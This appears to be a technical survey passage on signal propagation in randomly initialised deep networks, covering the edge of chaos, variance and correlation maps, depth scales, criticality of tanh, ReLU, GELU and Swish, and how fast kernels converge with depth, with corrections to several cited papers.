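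A more serious disagreement is about which phase an activation belongs to. *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2024) uses the same slope to classify activations as low-disorder, sparse or high-disorder. It lists GELU as low-disorder and the normal distribution function as high-disorder. The slopes calculated above, 1.072 for GELU and 0.276 for the distribution function, imply the reverse, so the paper appears to have swapped the two entries. If its list were correct, a deep GELU network would send all correlations to 1.

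Di Lillo and colleagues also misprint the threshold for the Gaussian activation. For φ(x) = e^{−ax²/2} with a > 0, the slope is μ = a²/(1 + 2a), which equals 1 at a = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. They give the condition as a² = 1 + √2, which would be right for e^{−a²x²/2}. At a = 2, the activation would be high-disorder under their condition, but its slope is 0.8. Their entries for the ReLU and its leaky variants, tanh, the exponential and the cosine agree with the formulas here. The misprints do not affect their theorems, which are stated in terms of the slope.

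## Weight and bias variance: the edge of chaos

The phases above are for networks where every neuron's input has variance 1. In practice, people use an activation without rescaling it, pick a weight variance and often add random biases, so the input variance can change from layer to layer. Tanh, for example, is almost linear on small inputs and almost a step function on large ones. The same activation can therefore be ordered at one choice of weight and bias variances and chaotic at another.

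### The variance map and the correlation map

Let the weights into a layer have variance σ_w² divided by the width of the previous layer, and let the biases have variance σ_b². If the inputs to the neurons of one layer have variance q, those of the next layer have variance

V(q) = σ_w² E[φ(√q Z)²] + σ_b².

This is the variance map, and a fixed point q* is a solution of V(q*) = q*. For tanh with non-zero biases, V starts at σ_b² and is increasing and concave, so it has exactly one fixed point, and the variance converges to it from any starting value. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, found that the variance of a tanh network often gets very close to q* within 4 layers, while correlations typically take about 20 layers to settle. They therefore set the variance of both inputs to q* and track only the correlation.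 *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) justifies this step by proving that the correlation maps of successive layers converge uniformly to the one at q*, provided that q* is positive and φ does not grow exponentially.

At q* the correlation between the neurons' inputs, biases included, follows the map

C(ρ) = (σ_w² E[φ(√q* X)φ(√q* Y)] + σ_b²)/q*,

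where X and Y are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ. To compare this with the earlier layer map, write ψ(x) = φ(√q* x) for the rescaled activation and b_k for its Hermite coefficients. Then

C(ρ) = [σ_b² + σ_w² b_0² + σ_w² Σ_{k≥1} b_k² ρ^k]/q*.

No coefficient is negative, and they sum to 1 because V(q*) = q*. So C is the layer map of a normalised activation, namely ψ after rescaling and with a larger constant term. The earlier results about G all carry over, including the existence of one limit ξ for all correlations strictly between −1 and 1. Since ψ′(x) = √q* φ′(√q* x), the slope at one is

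χ = C′(1) = σ_w² E[ψ′(Z)²]/q* = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* Z)²].

This χ plays the same role as μ. The network is ordered for χ < 1 and chaotic for χ > 1, and the edge of chaos is the set of pairs (σ_w², σ_b²) at which χ = 1. Hayou (2021), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks*, plots the output of a random tanh network over a square of inputs for both phases and the edge. The output is almost constant in the ordered phase and looks like noise in the chaotic phase. At the edge, it varies smoothly across the square.

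### How tanh networks come to have an ordered phase

Tanh is centred, and every centred nonlinear activation is chaotic at unit variance. Yet Poole and colleagues draw a phase diagram for tanh with a large ordered region. The difference comes from the biases, which are the same for every input and so add a common component to all representations, just as a non-zero mean of φ would.

The size of this effect follows from the fixed-point equation. Let μ_q be the slope at one of the rescaled activation ψ without any bias, E[ψ′(Z)²]/E[ψ(Z)²]. Since σ_w² E[ψ(Z)²] = q* − σ_b²,

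χ = μ_q (1 − σ_b²/q*).

For tanh, μ_q is above 1 at every positive q*, so a network with positive q* and no biases is chaotic. Biases lower χ in proportion to their share of the variance. At q* = 1, where μ_q = 1.178, the network is at the edge of chaos when the biases supply 15.1 per cent of each neuron's input variance, and it is ordered when they supply more.

There is also an ordered region when σ_b = 0, although "ordered" there describes the distances between representations and not their correlations. Because tanh² x ≤ x², the variance map satisfies V(q) ≤ σ_w² q, so for σ_w² < 1 the variance shrinks to q* = 0. The correlation map is undefined at q*, where its formula becomes 0/0, but σ_w² E[φ′(√q* Z)²] is still defined and equals σ_w². It measures how a layer changes the squared distance between nearby representations. This distance shrinks because the representations themselves shrink,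 while the angle between them hardly changes once tanh has become nearly linear. For example, with σ_w² = 0.5 and a starting variance of 1, the slopes of the successive correlation maps are 1.178, 1.024 and 1.005, and they approach 1 so quickly that their product is only about 1.21. For two nearby inputs, 1 − ρ therefore grows by about a fifth and then stops changing, while the squared length of each representation roughly halves with every further layer.

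For σ_w² just above 1 and no biases, a small positive fixed point appears at q* ≈ (σ_w² − 1)/2. The network is then only slightly chaotic, with χ ≈ 1 + (σ_w² − 1)²/3. As σ_w² grows, more of the tanh neurons saturate and χ rises further above 1.

The table follows tanh across the phase diagram at σ_b² = 0.05, the bias variance in many of the experiments described below.

| σ_w² | q* | χ | Limit ξ | Phase |
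|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.76 | 1 | ordered |
| 1.5 | 0.418 | 0.94 | 1 | ordered |
| 1.761 | 0.570 | 1 | 1 | edge |
| 2.5 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 0.45 | chaotic |
| 4 | 2.20 | 1.34 | 0.17 | chaotic |

*Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) gives the edge value as σ_w² = 1.760955, with q* = 0.570048. These values hold in the limit of infinite width. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) describes how the edge shifts at finite width.

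One can trace the whole edge by choosing q*, solving χ = 1 for σ_w², and then solving V(q*) = q* for σ_b². For tanh this gives a curve that starts at (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0) and passes through (1.76, 0.05), (2.15, 0.15) and (2.86, 0.51). Near its starting point σ_b² ≈ (σ_w² − 1)³/6, so the curve leaves the σ_w² axis with zero slope, and even a tiny bias variance noticeably raises the critical σ_w².

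With strong weights, the limiting correlation ξ between inputs is close to 0, but any bias keeps it positive, because ξ = C(ξ) ≥ C(0) ≥ σ_b²/q*. Poole and colleagues give the limit as 0, writing that strong weights eventually overwhelm the biases and make inputs orthogonal. At σ_w = 4 and σ_b = 0.3, the setting of many of their simulations, ξ is about 0.03.

### The ReLU has a single critical point

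For the ReLU the second moment is exactly proportional to the variance, so

V(q) = σ_w² q/2 + σ_b² and σ_w² E[φ′(√q Z)²] = σ_w²/2 for every q.

For a ReLU network with σ_w² < 2, the variance converges to σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2) and χ is below 1. If σ_w² > 2, the variance grows exponentially and there is no finite q*. If σ_w² = 2, each layer adds σ_b² to the variance, so it stays bounded with depth only if there are no biases. The edge of chaos for the ReLU is therefore the single point σ_w² = 2, σ_b = 0, whereas for tanh it is a curve. This point is also the standard "Kaiming" initialization for ReLU networks.

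In a ReLU network without biases, moving σ_w² away from 2 makes lengths and gradients explode or vanish. The correlations still follow the critical layer map, because rescaling the ReLU's input does not change that map.

### Curves in the chaotic phase

Poole and colleagues wanted to explain why deep networks can represent complicated functions. They took a circle of inputs, already at the fixed-point variance, and followed its image through random tanh layers. Let v be the squared speed at which the image moves as one goes round the circle, divided by the width. Let κ be its curvature, the inverse radius of the circle that fits it best at a point, multiplied by the square root of the width. In a wide network

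v_l = χ v_{l−1} and κ_l² = κ_{l−1}²/χ + 3χ_2/χ²,

where χ_2 = σ_w² E[φ″(√q* Z)²]. A layer multiplies the length of the curve by √χ. This stretching also straightens the curve, which accounts for the division of κ² by χ, but the bend in the activation adds new curvature at every layer. In the chaotic phase the additions balance the straightening, and κ² converges to 3χ_2/(χ(χ − 1)).

The product κ²v is the squared rate at which the curve's direction turns. Multiplying the two recursions gives

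κ_l² v_l = κ_{l−1}² v_{l−1} + (3χ_2/χ) v_{l−1}.

In the ordered phase v shrinks geometrically, so the turning stays bounded however deep the network is. At the edge v is constant and the squared turning rate grows linearly. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, it starts at 1 and increases by about 0.97 per layer. In the chaotic phase the squared turning rate grows exponentially. At σ_w = 4 and σ_b = 0.3, χ is about 2.37, so ten layers lengthen the curve about 74-fold, while its normalised radius of curvature falls from 3.5 to about 0.76. Stretching the curve linearly by the same factor would have increased the radius 74-fold. Simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer agreed closely with the recursions.

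A shallow network cannot stretch a curve this much. Suppose φ is non-decreasing and its values span a range R. As one moves along the curve, each hidden neuron's output travels at most R before turning back, and it can turn back only when its input does. Poole and colleagues conclude that the image of the curve in a single hidden layer of N_1 neurons has length at most N_1(1 + s)R, where s bounds the number of turns. For tanh and a circle, this bound is 4√N_1 after dividing by √N_1. They print 2√N_1, which does not match their theorem. To stretch the curve as much as a chaotic network of depth L, a shallow network therefore needs a width that grows at least in proportion to χ^L.

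The bound applies to bounded monotone activations. It is consistent with the earlier result that one hidden layer can reproduce any composed kernel, because that result uses a specially designed activation that need not be bounded or monotone.

Poole and colleagues also fitted linear readouts of random networks to functions on the circle. Deep chaotic networks could fit rapidly oscillating functions, while a network with one hidden layer could not, even at a width of 10,000. When they traced a flat decision boundary in the last layer back to the input, some of its curvatures grew exponentially with depth.

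These results concern which functions a random network makes available. They don't establish whether gradient descent can train a network that starts in the chaotic phase, where two similar images can receive nearly unrelated representations.

### Depth scales and the training grid

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, took up the training question. Their hypothesis was that a network can learn only if information about its inputs survives to the last layer. Near the limit ξ, each layer multiplies the remaining distance |ρ − ξ| by about C′(ξ), so the distance decays like e^{−l/ℓ_c} with

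ℓ_c = −1/ln C′(ξ).

Schoenholz and colleagues write ξ_c for the depth scale ℓ_c. In the ordered phase, ξ = 1 and C′(ξ) = χ. In the chaotic phase, the relevant slope is the one at the lower fixed point, which is below 1. At the edge, the slope is 1 and ℓ_c is infinite, so the decay is slower than exponential. For the four off-edge rows of the tanh table, in order, ℓ_c is 3.6, 15.8, 11.8 and 7.0 layers.

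The variance also has a depth scale, ℓ_q = −1/ln V′(q*). For tanh, it stays short even at the edge of chaos. When σ_b² = 0.05, the slope V′(q*) at the edge is 0.52, which gives ℓ_q ≈ 1.5 layers. The effect of an input's length therefore fades within a few layers, while the effect of the angle between two inputs persists much deeper into the network.

Gradients follow a similar rule in the backward pass, where each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by χ if all layers have the same width. Over 100 layers, the mean squared gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10¹² at the table's value of χ for σ_w² = 1, and grows by a factor of about 6 × 10¹² at its value for σ_w² = 4. The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. Schoenholz and colleagues tested the result on networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons,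 using MNIST images of handwritten digits, and found that gradients vanished or exploded at close to the predicted rates. They attribute the deviations near the edge of chaos mainly to finite width.

For the main experiment they trained fully connected networks on MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with depths from 10 to 300, σ_w² from 1 to 4 and σ_b² = 0.05. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and RMSProp, a variant that adapts the step size of each weight, and measured training accuracy at each depth and weight variance after 200 to 14,000 steps. The maximum trainable depth peaked at the edge of chaos and roughly followed L = 6ℓ_c on both data sets and with both optimisers. This rule gives a maximum of about 22 layers at σ_w² = 1, 95 at 1.5, 71 at 2.5 and 42 at 4. Networks nearer the edge also trained faster.

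Schoenholz and colleagues read the factor of 6 off the plots and had no explanation for it. They also used one learning rate for all weight variances at a given depth, so part of the boundary could be due to the learning rate rather than the loss of information. The comparison measured whether networks fit their training data and did not aim for good test accuracy. Test accuracy was 98 per cent on MNIST and 55 per cent on CIFAR-10.

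Their dropout experiment helps to separate two possible causes of training failure: badly scaled gradients and lost correlations. Dropout switches off a random subset of neurons and rescales the rest. Two copies of the same input get different subsets, which adds to the variance of each copy but not to their covariance. Their correlation therefore falls below 1 after a single layer, so ρ = 1 is no longer a fixed point and ℓ_c stays finite for every weight variance. The size of the gradient can still be stable, so if it were the limiting factor, very deep networks should still train near the edge of chaos found without dropout. Instead, dropping 1 per cent of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ℓ_c continued to predict the trainable region.

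Later work supports the importance of the edge for plain deep networks. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD. Networks with 3 layers learned from every initialization tested, but those with 30 or 300 layers learned only when initialized at the edge.

Even at the edge, training speed and final performance depend on the activation function and the point chosen on its edge, as the same three researchers show in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019). *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) finds large differences along the tanh edge. Far out on the curve, the variances are large and most neurons saturate, which impeded learning within the roughly 100 epochs of training. Learning begins to suffer around what the paper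 calls the line of uniformity, where the outputs of the last layer's neurons are spread most evenly over their range. Unlike the edge of chaos, this line marks a gradual change, and it matters in shallow networks too.

### When the variance itself is critical

Schoenholz and colleagues place a tanh network at the edge when χ = 1, regardless of how the variance behaves. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, require a critical network to preserve small differences in both the length and the direction of an input. Each layer multiplies a small difference in squared length by V′(q*), which they call the parallel susceptibility. They call χ the perpendicular susceptibility, and criticality requires both to equal 1. Most of the tanh edge does not meet this condition. For example, V′(q*) = 0.52 at σ_b² = 0.05.

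The first step in finding critical points is to look for a variance q at which the ratio of the two susceptibilities is 1. The weight variance cancels from this ratio, and the bias variance does not appear in it. The second step is to solve for σ_w² and σ_b². The results sort activations into the classes below.

| Behaviour of the variance | Activation | Critical (σ_w², σ_b²) | q* |
|---|---|---|---|
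| Preserves every variance | ReLU | (2, 0) | any |
| Decays slowly to zero | tanh, sine | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Stable from one side only | GELU | (1.983, 0.173) | 3.56 |
| Stable from one side only | Swish | (1.988, 0.555) | 14.3 |
| No critical point | sigmoid, softplus, powers x², x³, … | none | none |

The tanh case follows from a Taylor expansion. Suppose φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) ≠ 0, with no biases and σ_w² = 1/φ′(0)². For small q,

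V(q) = q + a q² + …, where a = φ‴(0)/φ′(0) + (3/4)(φ″(0)/φ′(0))².

For tanh, a = −2, so 1/q increases by about 2 per layer and the variance after l layers is close to 1/(2l). This decay is slow enough for a signal to survive many layers. For Swish (a = 3/4) and GELU (a = 6/π), a is positive, so the variance moves away from zero.

Swish and GELU each have another critical point at a positive variance q*. There V touches the diagonal without crossing it, so the variance converges to q* from one side and moves away from it on the other. It converges from above in GELU networks and from below in Swish networks. The curvature of V at these points is tiny, especially for Swish, so over a moderate number of layers both kinds of network behave much like ReLU networks.

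The sigmoid satisfies the ratio condition only at q = 0, where it would need an impossible bias variance of −(φ(0)/φ′(0))² = −4. It can still reach χ = 1, but only with large weights. Without biases, this takes σ_w² of about 103, and V′(q*) is then only about 0.06. Softplus, log(1 + e^x), a smooth relative of the ReLU, never satisfies the ratio condition.

Roberts and colleagues conclude that GELU and Swish are worse than the ReLU, and they recommend tanh to anyone who wants a smooth activation. This advice depends on the architecture. The stability of V matters much less in a network that normalises its representations at every layer, because the normalisation resets the variance each time.

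### Mixing activations to reach criticality

The ReLU preserves every variance, but its kink at zero is a drawback for methods that need second derivatives, such as networks that solve differential equations. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, try to preserve every variance with smooth activations instead. Each neuron in their network independently receives Swish with probability p and tanh otherwise, and keeps that activation throughout training. Tanh makes the variance shrink and Swish makes it grow, so they look for the value of p at which the two effects cancel.

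In a wide layer, the average over neurons becomes an average over the two activations:

V(q) = σ_w² [p E_Swish(q) + (1 − p) E_tanh(q)],

where E_Swish(q) and E_tanh(q) are the second moments of the activations at variance q. If every neuron instead applied the weighted sum of Swish and tanh, a cross term would appear and the dependence on p would no longer be linear. For small q the second moments are

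E_Swish(q) = q/4 + 3q²/16 + … and E_tanh(q) = q − 2q² + ….

Lesser and Chowdhury leave out biases and choose σ_w² so that V has slope 1 at zero. The q² term then vanishes when 3p/16 = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 32/35 ≈ 0.914. Mixing tanh with ReLU would not work, because ReLU has no q² term to cancel tanh's.

They simulated networks with 20 layers of 500 neurons and an input variance of 1. The variance stayed level at p ≈ 0.83, not 0.914. Below this value it shrank with depth and above it it grew. Both susceptibilities were close to 1 at the same p. Reducing the input variance to 0.05 moved the transition to about 0.89. Lesser and Chowdhury attribute the gap to the finite size of the inputs and derive a correction that lowers the critical p. (Their text says that larger inputs call for more Swish, but their formula gives less.)

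The full variance map accounts for both simulated values. The variance stays constant across layers when V(q) = q at the variance that the first layer produces. If that layer uses the same σ_w² as the others, an input variance of 1 becomes about 2.6, and solving V(q) = q gives p ≈ 0.82. An input variance of 0.05 becomes 0.15, which gives p ≈ 0.90. At p ≈ 0.82, the slope V′ at the fixed point is about 1.06, so a small deviation from the fixed point grows by about 6 per cent per layer. This mixture preserves only one variance, so a different input scale needs a different p, whereas the ReLU preserves the variance of all inputs.

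Lesser and Chowdhury then trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with 100 random starts for each p. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate p on both datasets. The best p was near 0.83 on MNIST and further from 0.83 on Fashion-MNIST. They also trained a larger network, with four hidden layers, on Fashion-MNIST with half the labels randomised. Mixtures near the critical proportion reached their best test accuracy sooner than mostly-Swish networks and held it longer than mostly-tanh networks before fitting the false labels.

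Criticality probably does not explain these gains. According to Lesser and Chowdhury's analysis, a network much shallower than the depth over which the variance drifts behaves as if it were critical at every p, and the variance can drift very little over two hidden layers. Having two kinds of neuron in each layer may itself be useful, as they suggest for the experiment with false labels. Training networks of 50 or 100 layers across the same range of p would be a better test, because at those depths the variance map predicts a clear difference between the critical mixture and nearby mixtures.

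## How fast the kernel reaches its limit

A network's phase determines the limit of its correlations, but not how many layers they need to get close to it. For seven networks, the table below lists the limit ξ and the distance |K_L − ξ| that remains after L layers when two inputs start at correlation 0.5. The networks have no biases, and every neuron's input has variance 1.

| Activation | Type | ξ | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1000 |
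|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^{ax − a²}, a² = 0.5 | ordered | 1 | 0.221 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻³¹ | 3.7 × 10⁻³⁰² |
| e^{x − 1} | critical, smooth | 1 | 0.393 | 0.139 | 0.0190 | 0.00199 |
| ReLU | critical, kinked | 1 | 0.391 | 0.102 | 0.00345 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| e^{ax − a²}, a² = 2 | chaotic, not centred | 0.203 | 0.165 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 5 × 10⁻³⁹² |
| sin(x) | chaotic, centred | 0 | 0.443 | 0.117 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷¹ |
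| (x² − 1)/√2 | centred, no linear part | 0 | 0.25 | 5.6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹ | 10^(−3.8 × 10²⁹) | 10^(−3.2 × 10³⁰⁰) |
| Step | chaotic, with a jump | 0.790 | 0.123 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁸⁶ |

After one layer, the kernels for the ReLU and e^{x − 1} are almost equally far from the limit, but after 1,000 layers the ReLU kernel is about 46 times closer. Each of these rates follows from the shape of G near the limit.

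### Exponential convergence away from the edge

In the ordered phase the limit is 1. Since 1 − ρ^k = (1 − ρ)(1 + ρ + … + ρ^{k−1}),

(1 − G(ρ))/(1 − ρ) = Σ_{k≥1} a_k² (1 + ρ + … + ρ^{k−1}) ≤ Σ k a_k² = μ.

Joudaki and Hofmann conclude that 1 − K_L(ρ) ≤ (1 − ρ)μ^L at every depth L. The one-layer ratio (1 − K_1(ρ))/(1 − ρ) approaches μ as ρ approaches 1, so the decay is of order μ^L. For the first row of the table, 1 − K_L is close to 0.398 × 0.5^L, while the bound is 0.5 × 0.5^L.

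They also use the bound to estimate the depth at which two inputs become numerically indistinguishable, ln(1/δ)/ln(1/μ) for numerical precision δ. For 32-bit numbers they take δ = 2⁻¹²⁸, which gives 47 layers for the sigmoid. This estimate is too high, because 2⁻¹²⁸ is close to the smallest number the format can hold, whereas neighbouring 32-bit numbers of ordinary size differ by a relative amount of about 2⁻²³. Two representations differ by a relative distance of √(2(1 − ρ)), so rounding makes them equal once 1 − ρ is near 2⁻⁴⁸. A sigmoid network reaches this point in about 18 layers.

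In the chaotic phase, the distance between K_L and ξ eventually shrinks like G′(ξ)^L. Schoenholz and colleagues' depth scale ℓ_c describes this decay. For the exponential with a² = 2, G′(ξ) = 2ξ ≈ 0.406. For a centred activation, ξ = 0 and G′(0) = a_1², the weight on the linear part, so K_L shrinks like a_1^{2L}. The value of a_1² is 0.93 for tanh, 0.85 for sin(x) and 0.73 for the centred ReLU. The kink in the centred ReLU doesn't change its rate, because G is smooth at 0 for every activation.

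These rates describe the last stage of convergence. Two very similar inputs must first separate, and while they are close together 1 − ρ grows by a factor of only μ per layer. For centred activations, Joudaki and Hofmann's bound covers both stages, with each layer multiplying |ρ|/(1 − |ρ|) by at most 1/(2 − a_1²). If all the nonlinear weight is on degree 2, the exact factor for positive ρ rises from a_1² at ρ = 0 to 1/(2 − a_1²) at ρ = 1. The bound is therefore nearly exact throughout for an almost linear activation such as tanh, but it can greatly underestimate the speed of convergence for a strongly nonlinear one. For sin(2x), a_1² is 0.15 and the bound's factor is 0.54.

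Hayou states uniform convergence in the chaotic phase only for pairs of inputs whose correlation is at least a fixed distance below 1. Convergence cannot be uniform over all pairs of distinct inputs, because K_L is continuous and K_L(1) = 1 at every depth.

Close to the edge, the two phases have nearly the same depth scale. If the slope of G at 1 is μ = 1 + δ for a small positive δ, and G″(1) is finite, a layer takes ε = 1 − ρ to approximately (1 + δ)ε − bε², where b = G″(1)/2. The non-zero fixed point of this map is ε = δ/b, where the slope is 1 + δ − 2δ = 1 − δ. Each layer therefore multiplies a small distance from the fixed point by about 1 − δ, and the depth scale is about 1/|μ − 1| on both sides of the edge. GELU fits this well, with μ = 1.072 and G′(ξ) = 0.93.

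If a centred activation has no linear part, then G′(0) = 0 and convergence is faster than exponential. Suppose the lowest degree in its Hermite expansion is m ≥ 2. Every power in G is then at least the m-th, so |G(ρ)| ≤ |ρ|^m and, as Joudaki and Hofmann note,

|K_L(ρ)| ≤ |ρ|^(m^L).

For (x² − 1)/√2 this is an equality with m = 2 when ρ is positive, so the number of zeros after the decimal point in the correlation roughly doubles with each layer. Centred versions of even functions such as |x| and cos(x) behave the same way. If the activation also has a small linear part, this behaviour ends once ρ falls below about a_1²/a_2², because the linear term of G is then larger than the quadratic one. Each layer after that multiplies the correlation by about a_1².

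### Critical networks with a smooth activation

At μ = 1 the linear terms cancel, and the first remaining term of G sets the rate. If the second derivative G″(1) is finite, a layer takes ε to

ε′ = ε − bε² + …, with b = G″(1)/2.

Taking reciprocals turns this into near-constant growth:

1/ε′ = 1/ε + b + (terms that vanish as ε → 0).

After L layers 1/ε is therefore close to bL, and

1 − K_L ≈ 2/(G″(1) L).

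For e^{x − 1}, G″(1) = 1, so the formula gives 0.02 at 100 layers, compared with 0.0190 in the table. Joudaki and Hofmann's bound for the critical case has the same form but replaces b with the total weight on degrees 2 and above, 1 − a_0² − a_1². For this activation, the bound is about 3.8/L, while the formula gives 2/L.

The leading term does not depend on the starting correlation, which enters through the initial value of 1/ε and shifts the result only by an amount of order 1/L². With e^{x − 1}, 1 − K_100 is 0.0194 for inputs that start at correlation 0 and 0.0190 for those that start at 0.5. So in a critical network, distinct inputs stay apart for a long time, but the distances between them gradually become nearly equal, whatever they were at the start. But in the ordered phase, the constant in front of μ^L depends on the starting correlation, so the ratios between small distances persist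 even though the distances soon become negligible.

For networks with weight and bias variances on the edge of chaos, Hayou and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem in their paper on activation functions. It applies to nonlinear activations whose second derivative is made of finitely many smooth pieces, which covers tanh, Swish and ELU, and it gives

1 − ρ_L ≈ β/L, where β = 2E[φ′(√q* Z)²] / (q* E[φ″(√q* Z)²]).

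This is the same formula as before, because C″(1) = σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* Z)²] and σ_w² E[φ′(√q* Z)²] = 1 on the edge. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, β is about 6.2. β grows without bound as σ_b approaches 0 along the edge, because the neurons' inputs become small, and tanh is almost linear for small inputs.

A larger β slows convergence, because no layer changes a non-negative correlation by more than 1/β. Hayou and colleagues suggest choosing σ_b so that β is roughly equal to the network's depth. A network of that depth would raise a correlation from 0.5 to about 0.67. Making σ_b much smaller also pushes q* toward 0, which makes the signal very weak. Hayou and colleagues tested the rule with tanh networks on MNIST, searching σ_b in steps of 0.02. The best value was 0.08 at depth 30 and 0.02 at depth 200, close to the rule's 0.071 and 0.022.

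At the end of the tanh edge, where σ_b = 0 and σ_w = 1/φ′(0), q* is 0 and the theorem no longer applies. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, show that the correlation there can converge to a limit that depends on the inputs. For the sine, for example, the variance q falls like 1/l with depth l, and for small q each layer changes the correlation ρ by about −ρ(1 − ρ²)q²/6. The total change is finite because Σ 1/l² converges. From a starting variance of 1 and correlation of 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.443 after one layer and settles at about 0.41. The variance goes to 0 slowly enough that the angle remains measurable. The angle also settles when the weights are smaller, but Combette and colleagues warn that the variance then soon becomes numerically indistinguishable from zero.

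This exception requires φ″(0) = 0. Otherwise the changes in correlation are of order 1/l, and their sum diverges unless the correlation approaches 1/2 or 1, the two limits that Combette and colleagues allow. For inputs of equal length, the change at layer l in their recursion is a positive multiple of (1 − ρ)(1 − 2ρ)/l. The change is positive when ρ is below 1/2 and negative when ρ is between 1/2 and 1, so the correlation between any two distinct inputs should approach 1/2.

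### The effect of a kink

For the ReLU, G″(1) is infinite and the expansion in whole powers of ε fails. Its derivative is G′(ρ) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, and arccos(1 − t) ≈ √(2t) for small t. Integrating from 1 − ε to 1 gives

1 − G(1 − ε) = ε − (1/π) ∫₀^ε arccos(1 − t) dt = ε − cε^{3/2} + …, with c = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.300.

The quantity that now grows at a nearly constant rate is ε^{−1/2}:

(ε′)^{−1/2} = ε^{−1/2}(1 − cε^{1/2} + …)^{−1/2} = ε^{−1/2} + c/2 + ….

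So ε^{−1/2} is close to cL/2 after L layers, and

1 − K_L ≈ 4/(c²L²) = 9π²/(2L²) ≈ 44.4/L².

Hayou and colleagues proved this limit by the same expansion. The formula is accurate only for deep networks. For inputs that start at correlation 0.5, it gives a value more than four times too large at 10 layers and still 29 per cent too large at 100 layers. In the limit, two distinct inputs are about 3π/L radians apart after L layers, or roughly half a degree at 1,000 layers.

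The exponent 3/2 comes from the kink at zero. The slope of the layer map is G′(ρ) = E[φ′(X)φ′(Y)], where X and Y are what one neuron receives from the two inputs. At the edge this can be rewritten as

1 − G′(ρ) = ½ E[(φ′(X) − φ′(Y))²].

For a smooth activation, φ′(X) and φ′(Y) differ by about φ″ times X − Y, and the mean square of X − Y is 2ε, so 1 − G′ is proportional to ε. For the ReLU, φ′(X) and φ′(Y) differ only when X and Y have opposite signs, and the difference is then as large as the jump in φ′. X and Y have opposite signs with probability θ/π, where θ ≈ √(2ε) is the angle between the inputs. So 1 − G′ is proportional to √ε, which is much larger than ε when the inputs are close.

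The kernel also approaches its limit faster when the kink is larger. If the normalised activation is linear on each side of zero and its slope jumps by J there, the same calculation gives 1 − K_L ≈ 18π²/(J⁴L²). The constant 18π²/J⁴ is about 44 for the ReLU, 11 for the absolute value, 69 for a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on the negative side and 1,110 for one with slope 0.5.

A residual connection also changes only the constant multiplying 1/L². Hayou and colleagues consider a residual ReLU network with weight variance σ² and no biases. The correlation moves σ²/(2 + σ²) times as far per layer as in the plain network, so 1 − K_L still falls like 1/L². When σ² = 2, this difference is four times as large as in a plain network of the same depth. Hayou and colleagues describe the plain ReLU network at the edge as behaving like a residual one, in that both follow the same power law.

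Joudaki and Hofmann give a slope of 0.95 for the ReLU. With their formula for numerical precision, this slope would make all inputs indistinguishable after about 1,700 layers. By the rate above, 1 − K_L is actually about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at that depth, which 32-bit arithmetic can easily resolve.

Gradients also behave differently for smooth and kinked activations. Under the same independence approximation as Schoenholz and colleagues, Hayou and colleagues show that each layer of the backward pass multiplies the covariance between the gradients for two inputs by the slope of the correlation map at the inputs' correlation at that layer. At layer l of a critical network, this slope is about 1 − 2/l for a smooth activation and 1 − 3/l for the ReLU, so over L layers the covariance falls like 1/L² for the smooth activation and 1/L³ for the ReLU. In their paper on the neural tangent kernel, Hayou and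 colleagues prove that this kernel, which sums contributions from all layers, approaches its limit at a different rate at the edge of chaos, log(L)/L.

### Do smooth activations train better?

Hayou and colleagues argue that smooth activations suit deep networks better because their kernels converge at a rate of 1/L, which is slower than 1/L². They trained fully connected networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons by stochastic gradient descent, after searching for a good learning rate. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks initialised at the edge.

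| Activation | MNIST, 10 epochs | MNIST, 100 epochs | CIFAR-10, 10 epochs | CIFAR-10, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66.8 | 93.6 | 26.5 | 36.6 |
| tanh | 89.8 | 97.2 | 34.1 | 44.1 |
| ELU | 96.1 | 97.6 | 36.0 | 45.8 or 47.8 |

Networks with any of the three activations stayed at about 10 per cent accuracy, the level of random guessing, when they started in the ordered phase with σ_w = σ_b = 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over a batch of inputs, did not improve on the edge initialisation, and tanh networks with it stayed near 10 per cent. The paper prints two values for ELU on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs.

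The activations rank in the order the theory predicts. At depth 200, 1 − K_L is about 0.001 for the ReLU and about 0.03 for tanh at σ_b² = 0.05. But the comparison covers only three activations, which differ in much more than smoothness. After 10 epochs on MNIST, ELU is more than 6 points ahead of tanh, although the kernels of both converge like 1/L. The experiment is much stronger evidence for initialising at the edge than for smoothness as the cause of the remaining gaps.

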